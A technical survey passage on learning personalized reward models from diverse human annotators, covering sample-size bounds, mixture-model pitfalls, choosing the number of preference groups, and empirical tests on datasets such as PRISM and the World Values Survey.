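A large dataset can still have too few comparisons per person or too few people per group. Suppose a developer has 30,000 comparisons. If 1,500 people made 20 each, there are many people but little evidence about each one. If 60 people made 500 each, sorting them into groups is easy, but a group that makes up 2% of the population will probably have only one or two members in the dataset. In both cases, every extra group leaves less data for learning each group's reward function. The developer therefore needs to consider the number of comparisons per person, the number of people per group and the number of groups separately.

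### Comparisons per person

The easiest case has two equally common types whose choice rates are already known. Let P_A(x) be the probability that someone of type A makes the sequence of choices x, and P_B(x) the probability for type B. The best rule assigns each person to the type that makes their choices more probable. Its error rate is

error = ½ Σₓ min(P_A(x), P_B(x))

The smaller of two positive numbers is never greater than the square root of their product. Substituting that square root gives the Bhattacharyya bound:

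error ≤ ½ Σₓ √(P_A(x) P_B(x)) = ½ ρⁿ, where ρ = √(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q))

Here n is the number of comparisons, and p and q are the probabilities that type A and type B pick the longer answer. Each comparison multiplies the bound by ρ because a person's choices are independent given their type. If both types are equally likely to pick the longer answer, ρ is 1 and more comparisons don't help. If they always choose differently, ρ is 0 and one comparison is enough.

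The bound is at most 5% when n is at least log(10) / (−log ρ). With rates of 80% and 30%, ρ is 0.864 and 16 comparisons suffice. With rates of 60% and 50%, ρ is 0.995 and it takes about 454 comparisons, which is 28 times as many for a gap one fifth as large. As a rule of thumb, halving the gap quadruples the number of comparisons needed.

The bound is conservative. An exact calculation gives 10 comparisons for the first pair of types and about 270 for the second. But the calculation is too optimistic for real data in other ways. For example, it assumes that every comparison separates the types, and a comparison on which they agree provides no information about which type an annotator is. If the 80% and 30% types differ on only one prompt in ten, the bound rises from 16 comparisons to about 160. Asking about prompts that divide people avoids many of these uninformative comparisons, which is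 the purpose of active questioning in variational preference learning.

Additional types matter less. With K equally common types, the bound becomes ½(K − 1)ρⁿ, where ρ is the value for the two types that are hardest to tell apart. If ρ stays at 0.864, going from two types to five raises the requirement from 16 comparisons to 26. The most optimistic assumption is that the types are known. In practice, EM learns them from the same annotators it is sorting, so sorting errors produce a worse reward model, which then causes more sorting errors.

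### Answers needed to detect lasting disagreement

A developer may only want to know whether a question divides people persistently, without sorting anyone. Saravanan and colleagues calculate how many answers are enough to decide whether persistent disagreement τ and the no-preference share α are above or below chosen thresholds. Let Γ be the smallest distance between a true value and its threshold, δ the acceptable probability of any mistake, and L = log(6 × number of questions / δ). For each question, it is enough to collect

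- 128 L / Γ² anonymous forced choices
- 32 L / Γ² pairs of repeated answers, each pair from one person
- 2 L / Γ² answers from people who are allowed to abstain

In the simulations, both thresholds are 0.15 and the closest true value is 0.02, so Γ is 0.13. For a single question and a 5% chance of a mistake, the formulas give impractically large sample sizes: 36,261 forced choices, 9,066 repeated pairs and 567 answers with abstention.

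These are worst-case guarantees. In the simulations, 512 forced choices, at most 64 repeated pairs and at most 64 answers with abstention were enough to distinguish questions that called for averaging, personalization or a better question. A normal approximation suggests that about 200 repeated pairs would reduce the error rate for τ to roughly 5%. That is still a lot for one question, so it makes more sense to estimate persistent disagreement for a category of prompts.

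### People per group

*MixDPO* (2026) lists the number of annotators in three public datasets: over 1,500 in PRISM, 3,196 in Community Alignment, and about 115 in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. A group that makes up 2% of the population would have about 30 members in PRISM, 64 in Community Alignment and 2 in Anthropic's data. A random sample of 115 people would have a 10% chance of including no one from that group.

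If each of the 1,500 people makes 20 comparisons, the group of 30 supplies 600 comparisons and everyone else supplies 29,400. Six hundred comparisons are enough to estimate one habit, such as how often members pick the longer answer, to within about 4 percentage points, but too few to fit a reward function with thousands of weights from scratch.

EM has to identify these people before it can learn from them, and the odds that any given annotator is a member start at 1 to 49. If members pick the longer answer 80% of the time and others 30%, and both rates are known, 20 comparisons per annotator are enough for the rule to find 29 of the 30 members, while wrongly including about two other people. If the rates are instead 60% and 50%, the rule finds nobody, because even someone who picks the longer answer all 20 times has only a 44% probability of being a member.

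When the groups are unknown, EM tends to merge a small group into a larger one, because the likelihood sums improvements over all annotators. A mild difference across the whole population can therefore raise the likelihood more than a large difference involving only 30 people. For example, suppose ten of each person's comparisons test length and the other ten test tone. The 30 people in the small group pick the longer answer 80% of the time, and everyone else picks it 30% of the time. On tone, half of all annotators pick the warmer answer 65% of the time and the other half 35%, regardless of their preference on length.

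When the model fits two groups, splitting people by length raises the expected log-likelihood by about 45 over a pooled model, while splitting them by tone raises it by about 198. The tone split fits better, but it puts about 15 of the small group's 30 members in each tone group, where they again make up 2% of the people. Both reward models then predict that people pick the longer answer 31% of the time.

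Fitting a third group may not help if EM starts from a poor assignment. For example, if the first assignment puts all 30 members in a group with 470 other people, that group picks the longer answer 33% of the time, compared with 30% elsewhere. The next round then has little basis for separating the members from the rest. EM may eventually move away from this assignment, but slowly, and Chidambaram and colleagues ran only five rounds of EM-DPO.

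Collecting more data at random is expensive. If each annotator makes 20 comparisons, a developer who wants 10,000 comparisons from a group that makes up 2% of annotators would need 500 members of that group, and so 25,000 annotators in total. Recruiting extra members directly would be far cheaper, but a developer can't do that until the group has been identified.

### Sharing data between annotators

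Without sharing information across annotators, learning even one person's reward function takes an unrealistic amount of data. Chidambaram and colleagues require each person's comparisons to span the features, so LoRe's 4,096 features would require at least 4,096 comparisons from each person. In one of their own experiments, 1,500 simulated annotators answered only 32 survey questions each.

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, analyze a model with the same structure as LoRe, with N annotators and k shared functions. If everyone makes n comparisons, the bound on the reward an annotator loses through estimation error has roughly the form

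loss ≤ constant × √[ kC / (Nn) + (k + log N) / n ]

where C measures the complexity of the reward functions being fitted. The first term shrinks when anyone adds comparisons. The second shrinks only when everyone makes more comparisons of their own. Park and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee a loss below a constant times √(k/n). Recruiting more people therefore improves what is shared, but halving this minimum loss takes four times as many comparisons from each person.

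Sharing reward functions among annotators greatly reduces the number of unknowns. For 1,500 annotators and 4,096 features, separate linear reward functions have about 6.1 million weights in total. With ten shared functions, the total is about 56,000. If each annotator supplied 20 comparisons, there would still be only 30,000 comparisons, so a developer would need fewer shared functions, more data or regularization.

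The upper bound depends on a diversity assumption, which requires annotators' weights to be spread over all k directions. If one of the shared functions rewards humor and only 2% of annotators care about humor, the guarantee becomes much weaker. Sharing data helps more with minorities whose tastes are unusual combinations of common ones than with minorities that care about something nobody else does.

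Park and colleagues also analyze sorting annotators into K groups. As K grows, one part of the bound increases because there are more reward functions to learn, and another decreases because the people within each group are more alike. The part that comes from learning the groups shrinks more slowly than the bound for individual weights, so halving it takes about 16 times as many comparisons per person, rather than four times as many. Park and colleagues attribute the slower rate mainly to their proof, which has to cover every possible assignment of people to groups, so the rate doesn't show that groups are worse in practice.

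Whether to recruit more people or ask each person more questions is the subject of a bound by Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*. It limits the difference between a model's average error on the training data and its average error in the whole population:

difference ≤ (1 / 3N) × [g + √(g² + 18gN(W/n + B))]

W is the average variance of the error within one person's comparisons, B is the variance of the average error between people, and g is log(2/δ), where δ is the probability that the bound fails. More comparisons per person reduce only the effect of W. Suppose 1,500 people make 20 comparisons each, W is 0.04, B is 0.01 and δ is 0.05. Getting unlimited comparisons from the same people would lower the bound by 8%, while doubling the number of people would lower it by 31%.

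For a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when every comparison comes from a different person, but having only one comparison per person would make it impossible to place anyone. The bound applies to the error of a given model and leaves out the difficulty of learning each person's weights. Barreto and colleagues handle that in a second stage, which fits a new user's weights as LoRe does.

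One experiment tested a model on simulated users who each liked or disliked 13 features of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs. Thirty comparisons were enough to adapt the model well to a new user, and with ten it correctly predicted about 70% of the user's choices. These users never contradicted themselves, so real people would probably have to make more comparisons.

In *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026), Kang proves that diversity among users can be necessary as well as helpful. The users' weights must together cover every direction of the shared representation in which an error could change someone's best response. If they do, a simple learning method loses a bounded total amount of reward, however long it runs. With a fixed dataset, the number of comparisons needed for an expected loss of ε grows in proportion to log(1/ε), so each tenfold reduction in loss requires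 the same number of extra comparisons. If the weights don't cover all those directions, the total loss of every method in a broad class grows at least logarithmically over time.

The theorem assumes a fixed, finite set of users whose identities are known, rewards that are linear in the shared representation, and parameters that stay within a closed and bounded set. It also assumes that each user has a single best response to each prompt, which beats every alternative by at least a fixed margin. This last assumption is hard to satisfy when a language model can reword its best answer without making it noticeably worse, although Kang argues that it is reasonable to treat imperceptible differences in quality as no difference.

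Even with a logarithmic rate, large constants can make the number of comparisons high. Kang's online simulation had ten users and ran for 400,000 comparisons, or about 40,000 per user, although most of the losses came early.

### Choosing the number of groups

The likelihood of the training data can't determine the number of groups, K, because adding a group never lowers the best achievable likelihood. One alternative is held-out likelihood. A researcher sets aside some annotators, fits mixtures with different values of K to the others, and picks the K that gives the highest probability to the choices of those set aside. If the goal is to describe new annotators, the researcher needs to set aside whole people, because setting aside only some of each person's comparisons tests how well the model predicts people whose other comparisons were used to fit it.

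Evaluation on held-out data can still miss a small group. If a researcher sets aside a fifth of the 1,500 annotators, that sample will include only about six of the 30 minority members. Random variation among the other 294 can hide a large improvement for those six.

Chidambaram and colleagues chose K with validation data from each of their simulated groups. Accuracy showed no trend as K increased, so they relied on reward margins, which measure how strongly a model favors the chosen response. The margins peaked or leveled off at four groups on both of their datasets. One dataset had four groups, based on four countries, but the other had three. The measure may be biased toward extra groups, because it uses the best available model for each simulated group and a larger K provides more models to choose from.

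Information criteria use all the data for fitting and subtract a penalty for each parameter from the log-likelihood. The penalty is 1 per parameter in the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and half the logarithm of the sample size in the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). Both are practical for a short questionnaire but can rule out small groups when reward functions have many parameters. Adding a group with 4,096 weights and a population share raises the penalty by 4,097 under AIC and by about 15,000 under BIC with 1,500 annotators. If a pooled model predicts the minority's 600 comparisons no better than chance, adding a group that predicts them all perfectly improves the log-likelihood by only 600 × log 2, or about 416.

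A third approach tests whether the groups are stable by refitting the mixture to many random subsets of annotators and measuring how often two people who share a group in one fit also share one in another. Unstable groups are a warning sign, but stable groups may not be real types, since k-means can split an even spread of tastes in the same place every time.

Choosing the number of groups can involve a lot of judgment. In *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization*, the silhouette score was highest with three clusters for English tweets but with two for Spanish ones (0.47, compared with 0.35 for three). The paper still uses three in both languages, because the two-cluster solution for Spanish put annotators who called 7% of tweets sexist together with others who called 89% sexist.

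That is a sensible choice for building a model that represents different labeling habits, but it doesn't show that there are three types of annotator. The English clusters had average "yes" rates of 22%, 44% and 64%, and the middle cluster contained 224 of the 348 annotators. Cutting a continuous distribution with a single peak into low, middle and high parts would give a similar result.

### Discrete types or a continuous spread

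When preferences vary continuously, the population has no distinct groups, and the number that BIC selects depends on how much data there is. Suppose annotators' rates of picking the longer answer are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and everyone makes four comparisons. With between about ten and 1,350 annotators, BIC will typically select two groups, with rates near 21% and 79%. With more annotators, it will typically select three, with rates near 11%, 50% and 89%.

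In this example, the number of groups then stays at three, because three groups can exactly reproduce the probability of every possible result of four comparisons. The limit rises with more comparisons per person. If each person makes n comparisons that test the same taste, a mixture never needs more than n/2 + 1 groups, rounded down, so 20 comparisons allow up to 11 groups. Real comparisons involve many tastes at once and allow far more groups.

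*Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* (Cai, Campbell and Broderick, 2020) proves that if a Bayesian mixture model's assumption about the distribution within each group is even slightly wrong, the estimated probability of any particular number of groups goes to zero as data accumulates, and the model keeps adding groups. If the researcher sets a maximum, the estimate typically ends up there. The theorem requires an identifiable mixture that can approximate the true distribution as closely as desired, and its main examples are normal distributions rather than preference data.

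The result also matters when annotators do fall into distinct types. Suppose there are two types, but members of each differ slightly in how much they care about length. A mixture that gives everyone in a group the same reward function is then slightly wrong, and with enough data it will split both types into smaller groups. So neither a rising K nor a K of two or three proves whether preferences are continuous or discrete.

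Extra groups can improve prediction even if they don't correspond to distinct types of people. Suppose people vary along one dimension and the model can place them accurately into K groups. The error from treating group members as identical falls in proportion to 1/K², while the error from estimating K reward functions rises in proportion to K divided by the amount of data. The best K grows with the cube root of the data, so eight times as much data supports twice as many groups. Chidambaram and colleagues accept that preferences most likely lie on a continuous spectrum, but defend discrete types as a standard approximation that is easier to interpret and to learn from limited data.

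A test for discrete types would have to compare them with a serious continuous alternative, rather than with a pooled model. It could work as follows:

1. Collect many comparisons per person, including at least four that test each taste of interest, since two groups and an even spread can look identical with three.
2. Fit a discrete mixture, a continuous model, and a mixture whose groups allow for individual variation. Compare how well they predict the choices of new annotators.
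3. Use the fitted continuous model to simulate many datasets with the same numbers of people and comparisons as the real one. Repeat the whole analysis on each.
4. Check whether the discrete mixture's advantage over the continuous model is larger in the real data than in, say, 95% of the simulated datasets.

The third step is only as reliable as the continuous model, so a researcher should try several, including skewed ones. If the evidence for groups appears only when the alternative is a normal distribution, the real distribution may be continuous but not normal.

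Seeing a gap between groups on a plot takes even more data. With 20 comparisons, a person's estimated rate has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Two equal-sized groups with true rates of 40% and 60% would then form a single hump, because two equally wide normal curves show a dip between them only if their centers are more than two standard deviations apart. With 100 comparisons per person, the standard error is about 5 points and the dip would be clear.

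No published study appears to have run such a test on people's choices between AI responses. A related study, *Drawing Lines in Psychological Space* (2026), applied k-means to simulated and real psychometric data. In one simulation with five planted populations, the silhouette score was highest with two clusters, while the fit improved little beyond about four. A version of k-means that compares directions instead of distances also gave four. Clustering can therefore find too few groups as well as too many. The silhouette score was higher here than in simulations without groups, so its size was more informative than the number of clusters it indicated.

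A single person can also have several patterns of preference, such as sometimes wanting hot coffee and sometimes iced. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) analyzes repeated choices by a single language model and finds that several hidden rankings predict them better than one. A test for groups among human annotators should therefore check whether assigning each person a lasting type predicts their choices better than a model in which everyone switches between the same rankings.

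## Do inferred preferences predict the judgments of real annotators?

Most of the tests described so far used simulated people, whose types the researchers had assigned. With real people, inferred preferences predict answers to value surveys fairly well. They have improved predictions of choices between chatbot responses only a little, if at all, although the methods may be missing weak preferences.

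Language models that imitate real people are not good substitutes for them either. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o imitate 497 real people based on their demographics and self-described values. After reading a person's four conversations with four chatbots, GPT-4o picked that person's favorite 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Its overall ranking of the chatbots was still close to the human one, so a simulation can be accurate on average even when it is wrong about most individuals.

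### The average vector and another person's vector

A personalized model can beat a pooled one for reasons unrelated to the individual user, such as more parameters or better training settings. To test for this, researchers can keep the trained model fixed and change only the user vector. One control replaces every user's vector with the population average, and another gives each user someone else's vector.

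The two controls measure different things, because vectors can contain information about individuals without improving predictions. Suppose 70% of people always choose the detailed answer, 30% always choose the brief one, and a method identifies each person's preference correctly 70% of the time. Its predictions are right 70% of the time with people's own vectors and 53% of the time with other people's, so the vectors contain information about individuals. But predicting "detailed" for everyone, without using the vectors, is also right 70% of the time.

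### Predicting survey answers

Xu, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, used both controls on the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire about religion, politics, ethics and other subjects. Their data covers 5,652 respondents in the US and UK. They turned almost every question into a choice between two opposing statements, for example that religion is or is not important in the respondent's life. They trained models on 3,956 respondents and tested them on 848 others. The models received about 130 answers from each test respondent and predicted about 86 more.

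VISTA's variational model is a version of variational preference learning (VPL) with 32 numbers in each user vector. It includes the swap loss that Kim and Kim introduced to counter posterior collapse. After the encoder computes a vector, 100 steps of gradient descent fit it more closely to the person's answers. Xu and colleagues compared this model with PAL, which gives each person an ideal point, and LoRe, which gives each person weights on shared reward functions. The table shows the percentage of answers each model predicted correctly, and the gain from using a person's own vector instead of another person's.

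| Model | Own vector | Average vector | Another person's vector | Gain over another person's (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VISTA's variational model | 78.9 | 72.7 | 70.2 | 8.7 (8.3 to 9.2) |
| PAL | 78.0 | 72.8 | 71.4 | 6.6 (6.1 to 7.1) |
| LoRe | 75.9 | 70.2 | 69.6 | 6.3 (5.8 to 6.8) |

All three models learned something about individual annotators. The variational model's lead over PAL is smaller than it looks in the last column. It is only 0.9 points more accurate than PAL with the right vector, and the rest of the difference in that column comes from its lower accuracy with the wrong vector.

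Gains were larger on questions that divided the respondents more evenly. On those questions, the variational model was right 71.1% of the time with a person's own vector, 58.7% with the average vector and 55.1% with another person's. LoRe did worse on the same questions with the average vector than with another person's. The average vector can be an unusual input that the model handles badly, so a separate pooled model is worth training as well.

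On PrimeX, a dataset of 858 Americans' opinions and beliefs, every model predicted only slightly better with a person's own vector than with another person's. In one test, the models received 18 answers about the world in general, such as whether it is a safe place, and predicted opinions on medicine, science and risk. The gain was 2.0 points for the variational model, 2.1 for PAL and 1.0 for LoRe. In a second version of the test, the gains ranged from 2.1 to 3.5 points.

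The full VISTA system also uses the vector to steer a language model, Llama-3-8B, by adding a different adjustment to its internal activations for each person. Much of the benefit disappeared in this step. On the World Values Survey, the steered model gave the respondent's answer 64.9% of the time with the respondent's own vector, 63.3% with the average vector and 62.6% with another person's. Even with the average vector, the variational model alone was more accurate than the steered model. Steering helped mainly where respondents disagreed with the majority, raising accuracy by 6.4 points, but the steered model got only 41% of those answers right.

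VISTA can also choose the questions. It selects the one whose answer is expected to be most informative about the person's other answers, and stops when the best remaining question would add little. On the World Values Survey, it stopped after an average of 8 of the 131 available questions and kept 94% of the accuracy gain from using them all, while a standard adaptive test kept at most 42%. The full gain is modest, however, since even 130 answers improved the steered model by only 1.6 points over the average vector in the main test. On PrimeX, VISTA used a quarter of the available questions and kept 63% of the gain.

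These results don't point to distinct types of people. When Xu and colleagues plotted the World Values Survey respondents by their answers, they found a smooth gradient with no clusters. VISTA's steering varied most along a dimension of religious traditionalism. A two-dimensional plot can't rule out groups that differ in other ways, but the vectors were useful even though the plot showed no groups.

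### Why survey answers may be easier to predict

One reason is that the questions overlap. The World Values Survey data has 226 items on 15 topics, or about 15 per topic. A model that has seen a dozen of someone's answers about religion has a good basis for predicting the next one. The PrimeX results fit this explanation, because gains were small when the models had to predict specific opinions from general beliefs, though they also had far fewer answers to work with.

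Survey respondents also answer the same questions, so a model can learn directly which answers go together. Chatbot users often write their own prompts, so two people may never judge the same pair of responses. Each survey item is about a single issue, whereas two chatbot responses can differ in length, tone, accuracy and opinion at once, so a choice between them doesn't show which difference mattered.

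People's judgments of chatbots are also inconsistent. Kirk and colleagues asked participants both to score and to rank the same four conversations. The conversation a participant scored highest came first in their ranking only 69% of the time, even though they made both judgments in the same session. This inconsistency limits how well any model can predict their judgments.

A method that predicts someone's survey answers therefore may not predict what they want from a chatbot. Xu and colleagues warn that values correlate only modestly with behavior, and that general moral values predict everyday behavior less well than context-specific ones.

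### What PRISM contains

Several studies have tested personalization on PRISM, a dataset of real people's conversations with chatbots. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) reports 1,500 participants, 8,011 conversations and 68,371 scored responses, each linked to the participant's pseudonymous identifier and detailed profile. The participants were English-speaking crowdworkers from 75 countries, and the responses came from 21 language models.

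Participants wrote their own prompts. In some conversations they could discuss anything, while in others they had to raise a topic that was controversial or related to their values. They scored up to four responses to their first prompt on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation then continued with the highest-scoring model, and they scored two of its responses at each turn. The chatbots were instructed to stay under 50 words, which limits the influence of length.

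The number of comparisons per person depends on how researchers convert scores into pairs. Bose and colleagues had about four training comparisons per person in their test of LoRe. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) used every pair of scores that differed by at least 10% and had a median of 22 comparisons per person after filtering.

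Those 22 comparisons contain less information than 22 separate judgments would. They came from a median of five conversations, and four scores for one prompt yield six pairs. One careless score can make up to three of those six pairs wrong, and a mixture model would still count all three as separate evidence.

### Personalized and pooled models on PRISM and Chatbot Arena

Ryan and colleagues compared several methods on PRISM and on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors write a prompt and choose between answers from two anonymous models. They kept only people with at least five comparisons and removed prompts where taste matters little, such as sorting a list of numbers, as well as pairs on which five language models all agreed. This left 131 Chatbot Arena users, with a median of seven comparisons each, and about 720 PRISM participants.

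SynthesizeMe represents a person with text instead of a vector. A language model first guesses why the person made each choice, and the method discards guesses that led to a wrong prediction. The language model then writes a short description of the person from the remaining guesses, and the method picks some of the person's past comparisons as examples. The description and examples go into the prompt of either a language model acting as a judge or a trained reward model.

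The table gives the percentage of choices that each method predicted correctly with Llama 3.1 8B, with 95% intervals.

| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Language model as judge, no personal information | 53.7 ± 4.1 | 52.8 ± 1.2 |
| Language model as judge, with SynthesizeMe | 61.6 ± 4.0 | 55.2 ± 1.3 |
| VPL | 54.9 ± 5.7 | 58.2 ± 1.8 |
| PAL | 56.7 ± 5.8 | 54.2 ± 1.7 |
| Pooled reward model | 68.3 ± 5.5 | 64.3 ± 1.7 |
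| Pooled reward model, with SynthesizeMe | 69.7 ± 5.3 | 62.7 ± 1.7 |

The pooled model beat VPL and PAL on both datasets, but it trained on the much larger unfiltered data. For Chatbot Arena, that meant about 23,000 comparisons, while the filtered training set had only 23 users. The comparison shows that a large amount of pooled data is more useful than a small amount of personalized data, but not how VPL or PAL would have done with the same amount of data as the pooled model, or with another person's vector.

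The comparison between the last two rows is fairer. Across three sizes of language model and two datasets, adding SynthesizeMe's text to the pooled reward model slightly improved accuracy in three of six cases, always within the margin of error. The descriptions did contain some information about individuals. PRISM participants had stated what they wanted from a chatbot, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether each description matched a participant's statement. With the largest language model, 56% of descriptions matched the same person's statement and about 47% matched a random person's.

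A bug in the released code appears to have affected the much better result that Bose and colleagues reported for LoRe on PRISM. They reported that LoRe correctly predicted 71.0% of choices by people who were not in the training data, compared with 61.0% for a pooled model, 59.0% for PAL and 58.2% for VPL, with standard deviations of about 1 point over 20 random splits. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found that the code stored the chosen response as ordinary text but the rejected one as a programming list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the chosen response by its punctuation. In their own runs, fixing this lowered LoRe's accuracy from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the pretrained reward model it builds on. Correspondence with Bose and colleagues indicated that the bug had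 also affected the published figures.

Bose and colleagues also tested LoRe on summaries of Reddit posts, using comparisons from 40 paid workers. On new workers, with 50 comparisons from each, LoRe was right 66.7% of the time, compared with 64.3% for the pooled model, 63.8% for PAL and 62.7% for VPL. The standard deviations were again about 1 point, and the test had no control with another person's weights. Eldagla and colleagues didn't repeat this test, so it isn't clear whether it had the same problem.

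### Testing the personal part separately

Eldagla and colleagues then ran a more direct test with their own variant of LoRe, which splits each person's weights into a shared part and a personal deviation. Setting the deviations to zero shows what they contribute.

Besides PRISM, they used Community Alignment, a dataset of comparisons by annotators in five countries. They took 200 people from it with a median of 225 comparisons each, about ten times as many as in Ryan and colleagues' version of PRISM. Training improved accuracy by 3 points over the pretrained reward model, to 67%, but all of this gain came from the shared part. Removing everyone's personal deviation changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. The deviations did not improve accuracy even for the 37 people with at least 250 comparisons. For people outside the training data, fitting a deviation to five comparisons lowered accuracy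 by 1.2 points, and fitting it to 50 matched the accuracy of the shared part alone.

On both datasets, a person's own reward function predicted their judgments no better than another person's did. On simulated people with planted tastes, it did better by 40 percentage points. The researchers also planted a strong preference in the PRISM data, with half the people on each side, while keeping the real number of comparisons per person. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so a shortage of data can't explain why the method found no individual preferences as strong as the planted one.

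Weaker preferences could still exist, or the method may have used the wrong features to detect preferences. The reward functions were linear in the internal features of a single pretrained reward model. That model learned to score responses the same way for everyone, so its features may not capture everything that people disagree about.

### Asking the participants themselves

Two years after the original study, Kirk and colleagues invited PRISM participants back to judge chatbots that had learned from their earlier scores. The 530 who took part, from 52 countries, talked to four chatbots without knowing which was which. The first was an ordinary Llama model. The second was trained further with DPO on everyone's PRISM data. The third was trained similarly but also had a learned vector for each participant, and the fourth received a written description of the participant in its prompt.

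After seeing one response from each chatbot, participants preferred the one with personal vectors in 32% of trials, the pooled one in 29%, the ordinary one in 22% and the one with a description in 18%. On a 100-point scale, the chatbot with personal vectors scored 1.5 points above the pooled one, which scored 4.3 points above the ordinary one. When participants ranked the chatbots after full conversations, the difference between the chatbot with personal vectors and the pooled one was not statistically significant.

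Most of the benefit therefore came from training on these people's preferences as a whole. No participant talked to a chatbot with someone else's vector, so even the 1.5 points could come from differences in training rather than from information about the participant. Two years had also passed, although 92% of participants agreed that what they had earlier written about how a chatbot should behave still reflected their preferences.

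### Disagreements that a clustering method could misread

Real annotators disagree for many reasons besides lasting differences in taste. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two public datasets in which several people judged each pair of responses. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, leaving out pairs with only ties and slight preferences. Annotators diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers examined a sample of these pairs by hand and recorded the likely causes. A pair could have more than one cause, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

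| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with several valid interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because of limited capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
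| Two different styles of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Factual errors and faulty output | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than mistakes. The exact percentages are uncertain, because agreement was only moderate when three of the researchers labeled the same examples. They also classified pairs of responses rather than people, but a clustering method finds a group only if the same people repeatedly take the same side.

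Vague prompts are unlikely to produce a false group of annotators if every comparison uses a new prompt. For example, when a HelpSteer2 prompt asked the chatbot to pretend to be a database server, one response described itself as a server and the other displayed a command line. Knowing which one someone prefers probably wouldn't help us much in predicting how they would interpret the next vague prompt. In PRISM, however, one interpretation can affect every comparison in a conversation, so it can be mistaken for a lasting preference. Researchers can check for this by testing each person's vector on separate conversations.

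Preferences about length and format are more likely to persist, and they are common, so a clustering method may well find them first. They can be a legitimate basis for a group, but it would be a mistake to interpret the group as a difference in values. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, every extra 100 characters in a first response multiplied the odds that participants would choose it by 1.57. If the longer response in a dataset is usually also the more cautious one, people who like detail and people who like caution will make the same choices, and a clustering method will put them together.

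Annotators' attitudes to refusals may persist too, but a dataset shows them only for annotators whose prompts led to a refusal. If annotators write their own prompts, a method could therefore group them by the subjects they ask about instead of by their preferences.

Factual errors are a more serious problem. Annotators who don't check facts will repeatedly disagree with those who do, so they will look like a group that doesn't mind errors. A chatbot trained for that group would give its members less accurate answers, which they may not want.

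Careless annotators can also form a group. Suppose someone clicks at random and happens to pick the longer answer in 10 of 20 comparisons. These choices are 87 times as probable under a reward function that ignores length as under one that favors the longer answer 80% of the time. A mixture model would therefore tend to put careless annotators in a group with no apparent preferences. Someone who always picks the response on the left would probably join them, because the reward model's input doesn't include where each response appeared on the screen.

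Repeating some pairs with the two responses in reverse order would help to identify annotators who click at random and those who always pick the left response. Those who click at random would choose a different response on about half of the repeated pairs, and those who always pick the left one would choose a different response on all of them. Since repetition can't distinguish random clicking from having no preference, a developer would need other evidence, such as very short reading times, before discarding anyone's data.

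## Do inferred groups match demographic groups?

Inferred groups might match demographic groups. If nearly everyone who prefers cautious answers were over 55, a developer could sort annotators by age and skip the mixture model. But if this preference were unrelated to age, a panel with the right number of people in every age band could still include too few who prefer cautious answers.

The available studies find little overlap between inferred groups and age, gender, ethnicity or education. They find strong overlap with politics, but only when the questions are political. Most of this evidence comes from ratings of single texts, such as whether a post is toxic, so it may not fully apply to choices between two chatbot responses.

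### Measuring the match

Imagine that 100 annotators come from two equally large demographic groups, and that a mixture model has sorted them into two clusters:

| | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic group A | 30 | 20 |
| Demographic group B | 20 | 30 |

With no connection between the two groupings, each cell would contain 25 people on average. The chi-squared statistic adds up the squared differences from those expected counts, each divided by the expected count:

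χ² = 4 × (5² / 25) = 4.0

A value this large would occur by chance slightly less than 5% of the time (p = 0.046), so a researcher could report a statistically significant association. But guessing each person's cluster from their demographic group would be right only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

Mutual information measures how much knowing one grouping reduces uncertainty about the other. If a person is equally likely to belong to either of two clusters, the uncertainty is 1 bit. Knowing the person's demographic group changes the odds to 60:40 and lowers the uncertainty to 0.97 bits, so the demographic label provides only 0.03 bits of information about the cluster.

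The adjusted Rand index considers pairs of annotators. It counts the pairs that both groupings put together, and compares this number with what chance would produce:

ARI = (observed − expected) / (maximum − expected)

In the example, 1,250 pairs of annotators are in the same group under both groupings. By comparison, 1,213 such pairs would be expected by chance and 2,450 if the groupings matched perfectly, so the index is (1,250 − 1,213) / (2,450 − 1,213), or about 0.03. The index is 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for unrelated ones.

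A larger sample changes the p-value much more than it changes these measures. With 1,000 annotators and the same 60:40 splits, chi-squared would be 40 and the association would be highly significant, but the mutual information would still be 0.03 bits and the adjusted Rand index would be 0.04.

Mutual information can't be negative, so in small studies even unrelated groupings can appear to share a meaningful amount of information. If a researcher sorted 100 annotators at random into four clusters and six age bands, the measured mutual information would average about 0.11 bits. To account for this, the researcher can shuffle the demographic labels many times and check how often the shuffled labels match the clusters at least as well as the real ones do.

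The adjusted Rand index can also mislead, because it penalizes groupings with different numbers of groups. If four equal clusters split each of two demographic groups in half, a person's cluster would determine their demographic group with certainty, but the index would be only 0.49.

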